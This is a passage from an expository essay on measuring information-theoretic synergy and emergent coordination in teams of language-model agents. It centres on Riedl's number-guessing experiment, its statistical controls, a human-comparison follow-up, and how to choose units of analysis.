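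The amount of synergy also depends on the formula. Suppose two reviewers each independently approve half of all changes at random, and the coordinator merges a change only if both approve. Together, the verdicts carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each carries 0.31 bits alone. One common formula sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with a measure based on privacy, which defines synergy as the most a signal can reveal about the outcome while revealing nothing about either verdict on its own. This measure gives 0.31 bits of synergy. Researchers have proposed many such measures, but none can have all the properties they want, because some of those properties are incompatible.

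### Ten agents guessing a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in a game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the total had to match a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the size of the group or one another's guesses. If they all follow the same strategy, the total tends to alternate between too high and too low.

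Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each also had an invented character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and a prompt to consider what the others might guess.

One measure, emergence capacity, was the synergy between two agents' current guesses about their joint guesses in the next round. Another, the practical criterion, compared the group with its members:

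score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions added together. Redundancy lowers the score because the sum counts shared information several times, so a negative score is inconclusive.

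Ten agents repeating the same pattern could produce spurious synergy, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any stable roles, while shuffling the order of the rounds disrupts coordination over time. Another control removed the behavior expected from a group of simple agents each searching for the number independently.

When Riedl pooled the groups, both emergence capacity and the practical criterion were above their shuffled baselines. Tested individually, about 32% of groups showed significant emergence capacity, but only about 3.5% passed the practical criterion at the 5% level. That is fewer than chance would usually produce, so the evidence from the practical criterion comes entirely from pooling. In a repeat with a small Llama model, 3.3% of groups passed, but the equivalent pooled test found no evidence of emergence.

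The third prompt also made the group's next error more predictable from the guesses of any three agents, but those guesses predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three. Riedl concludes that pairwise alignment kept these groups stable. The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better.

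The results for emergence capacity depend heavily on the analysis. Riedl had sorted the guesses into two levels, low and high. With three levels, the p-values for synergy were:

| Condition | After removing steady trends | After removing independent search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

A low value is evidence of synergy, so the two controls lead to opposite conclusions about which groups have it. Riedl considers the second control stricter and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That is plausible, since removing independent search is closer to what the experiment was meant to isolate. But a reader who saw only one column would misjudge how robust the result is.

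For text, researchers also have to choose a language model to estimate the probability of each message, because they can't count how often every possible message occurs. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) used three models to decompose the information that pairs of premises in essays carry about a claim. Average synergy was positive with all three, but the amounts weren't comparable across models because each assigns its own probabilities to tokens.

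No independent group appears to have repeated Riedl's synergy tests on new data. The closest work is *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, by Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026). They ran the same kind of game with several other models in groups of 2 to 17 and compared the results with earlier data from people. When the total was too high by 10, human groups lowered it by about 8 on average, while the models lowered it by about 14 and overshot.

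Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which made it easier for the others to adjust the total. With numerical feedback, 4% of players did this in small groups and 19% in large ones. No model did so in any condition, which suggests that the models lacked one of the simplest useful roles. This is consistent with Riedl's finding that agents differ in stable ways, because an agent can guess lower than the others on average and still change its guess every round. Maini and colleagues didn't measure synergy, so their results can't confirm or refute the main claim.

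### No units, or several sets of them

The units depend on the question, the cutoff and the measure, so a system can have several valid sets of units at once. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed causal graph shows two agents with different objectives: the actor aims for a high rating from the critic, and the critic aims for accurate predictions. A coarser graph, which is also accurate, shows one agent that aims for reward.

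Some sets of units are wrong, even though more than one is allowed. For example, a third plausible graph treats only the critic as an agent. This is wrong because it implies that the system doesn't act to influence the reward, when in practice it does.

In the code-review team, too, someone who edits prompts might work with roles, someone forecasting merges might treat the planner and coder as a pair, and someone repairing the reviewer's network needs features. Their predictions about the same experiment have to agree. If the pair-level description predicts that blocking the coder's messages to the reviewer won't affect merges, and reruns show that it does, that description is wrong, or at least too coarse for this question.

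A team of agents could also lack useful units between the call and the whole system. Every agent might affect every other about equally, so no cutoff would separate subgroups. Or the strong links might change with each request, joining the planner and coder on one and the coder and reviewer on the next. An investigator could still explain each run call by call, but knowing which agents worked together on one request wouldn't help predict the next.
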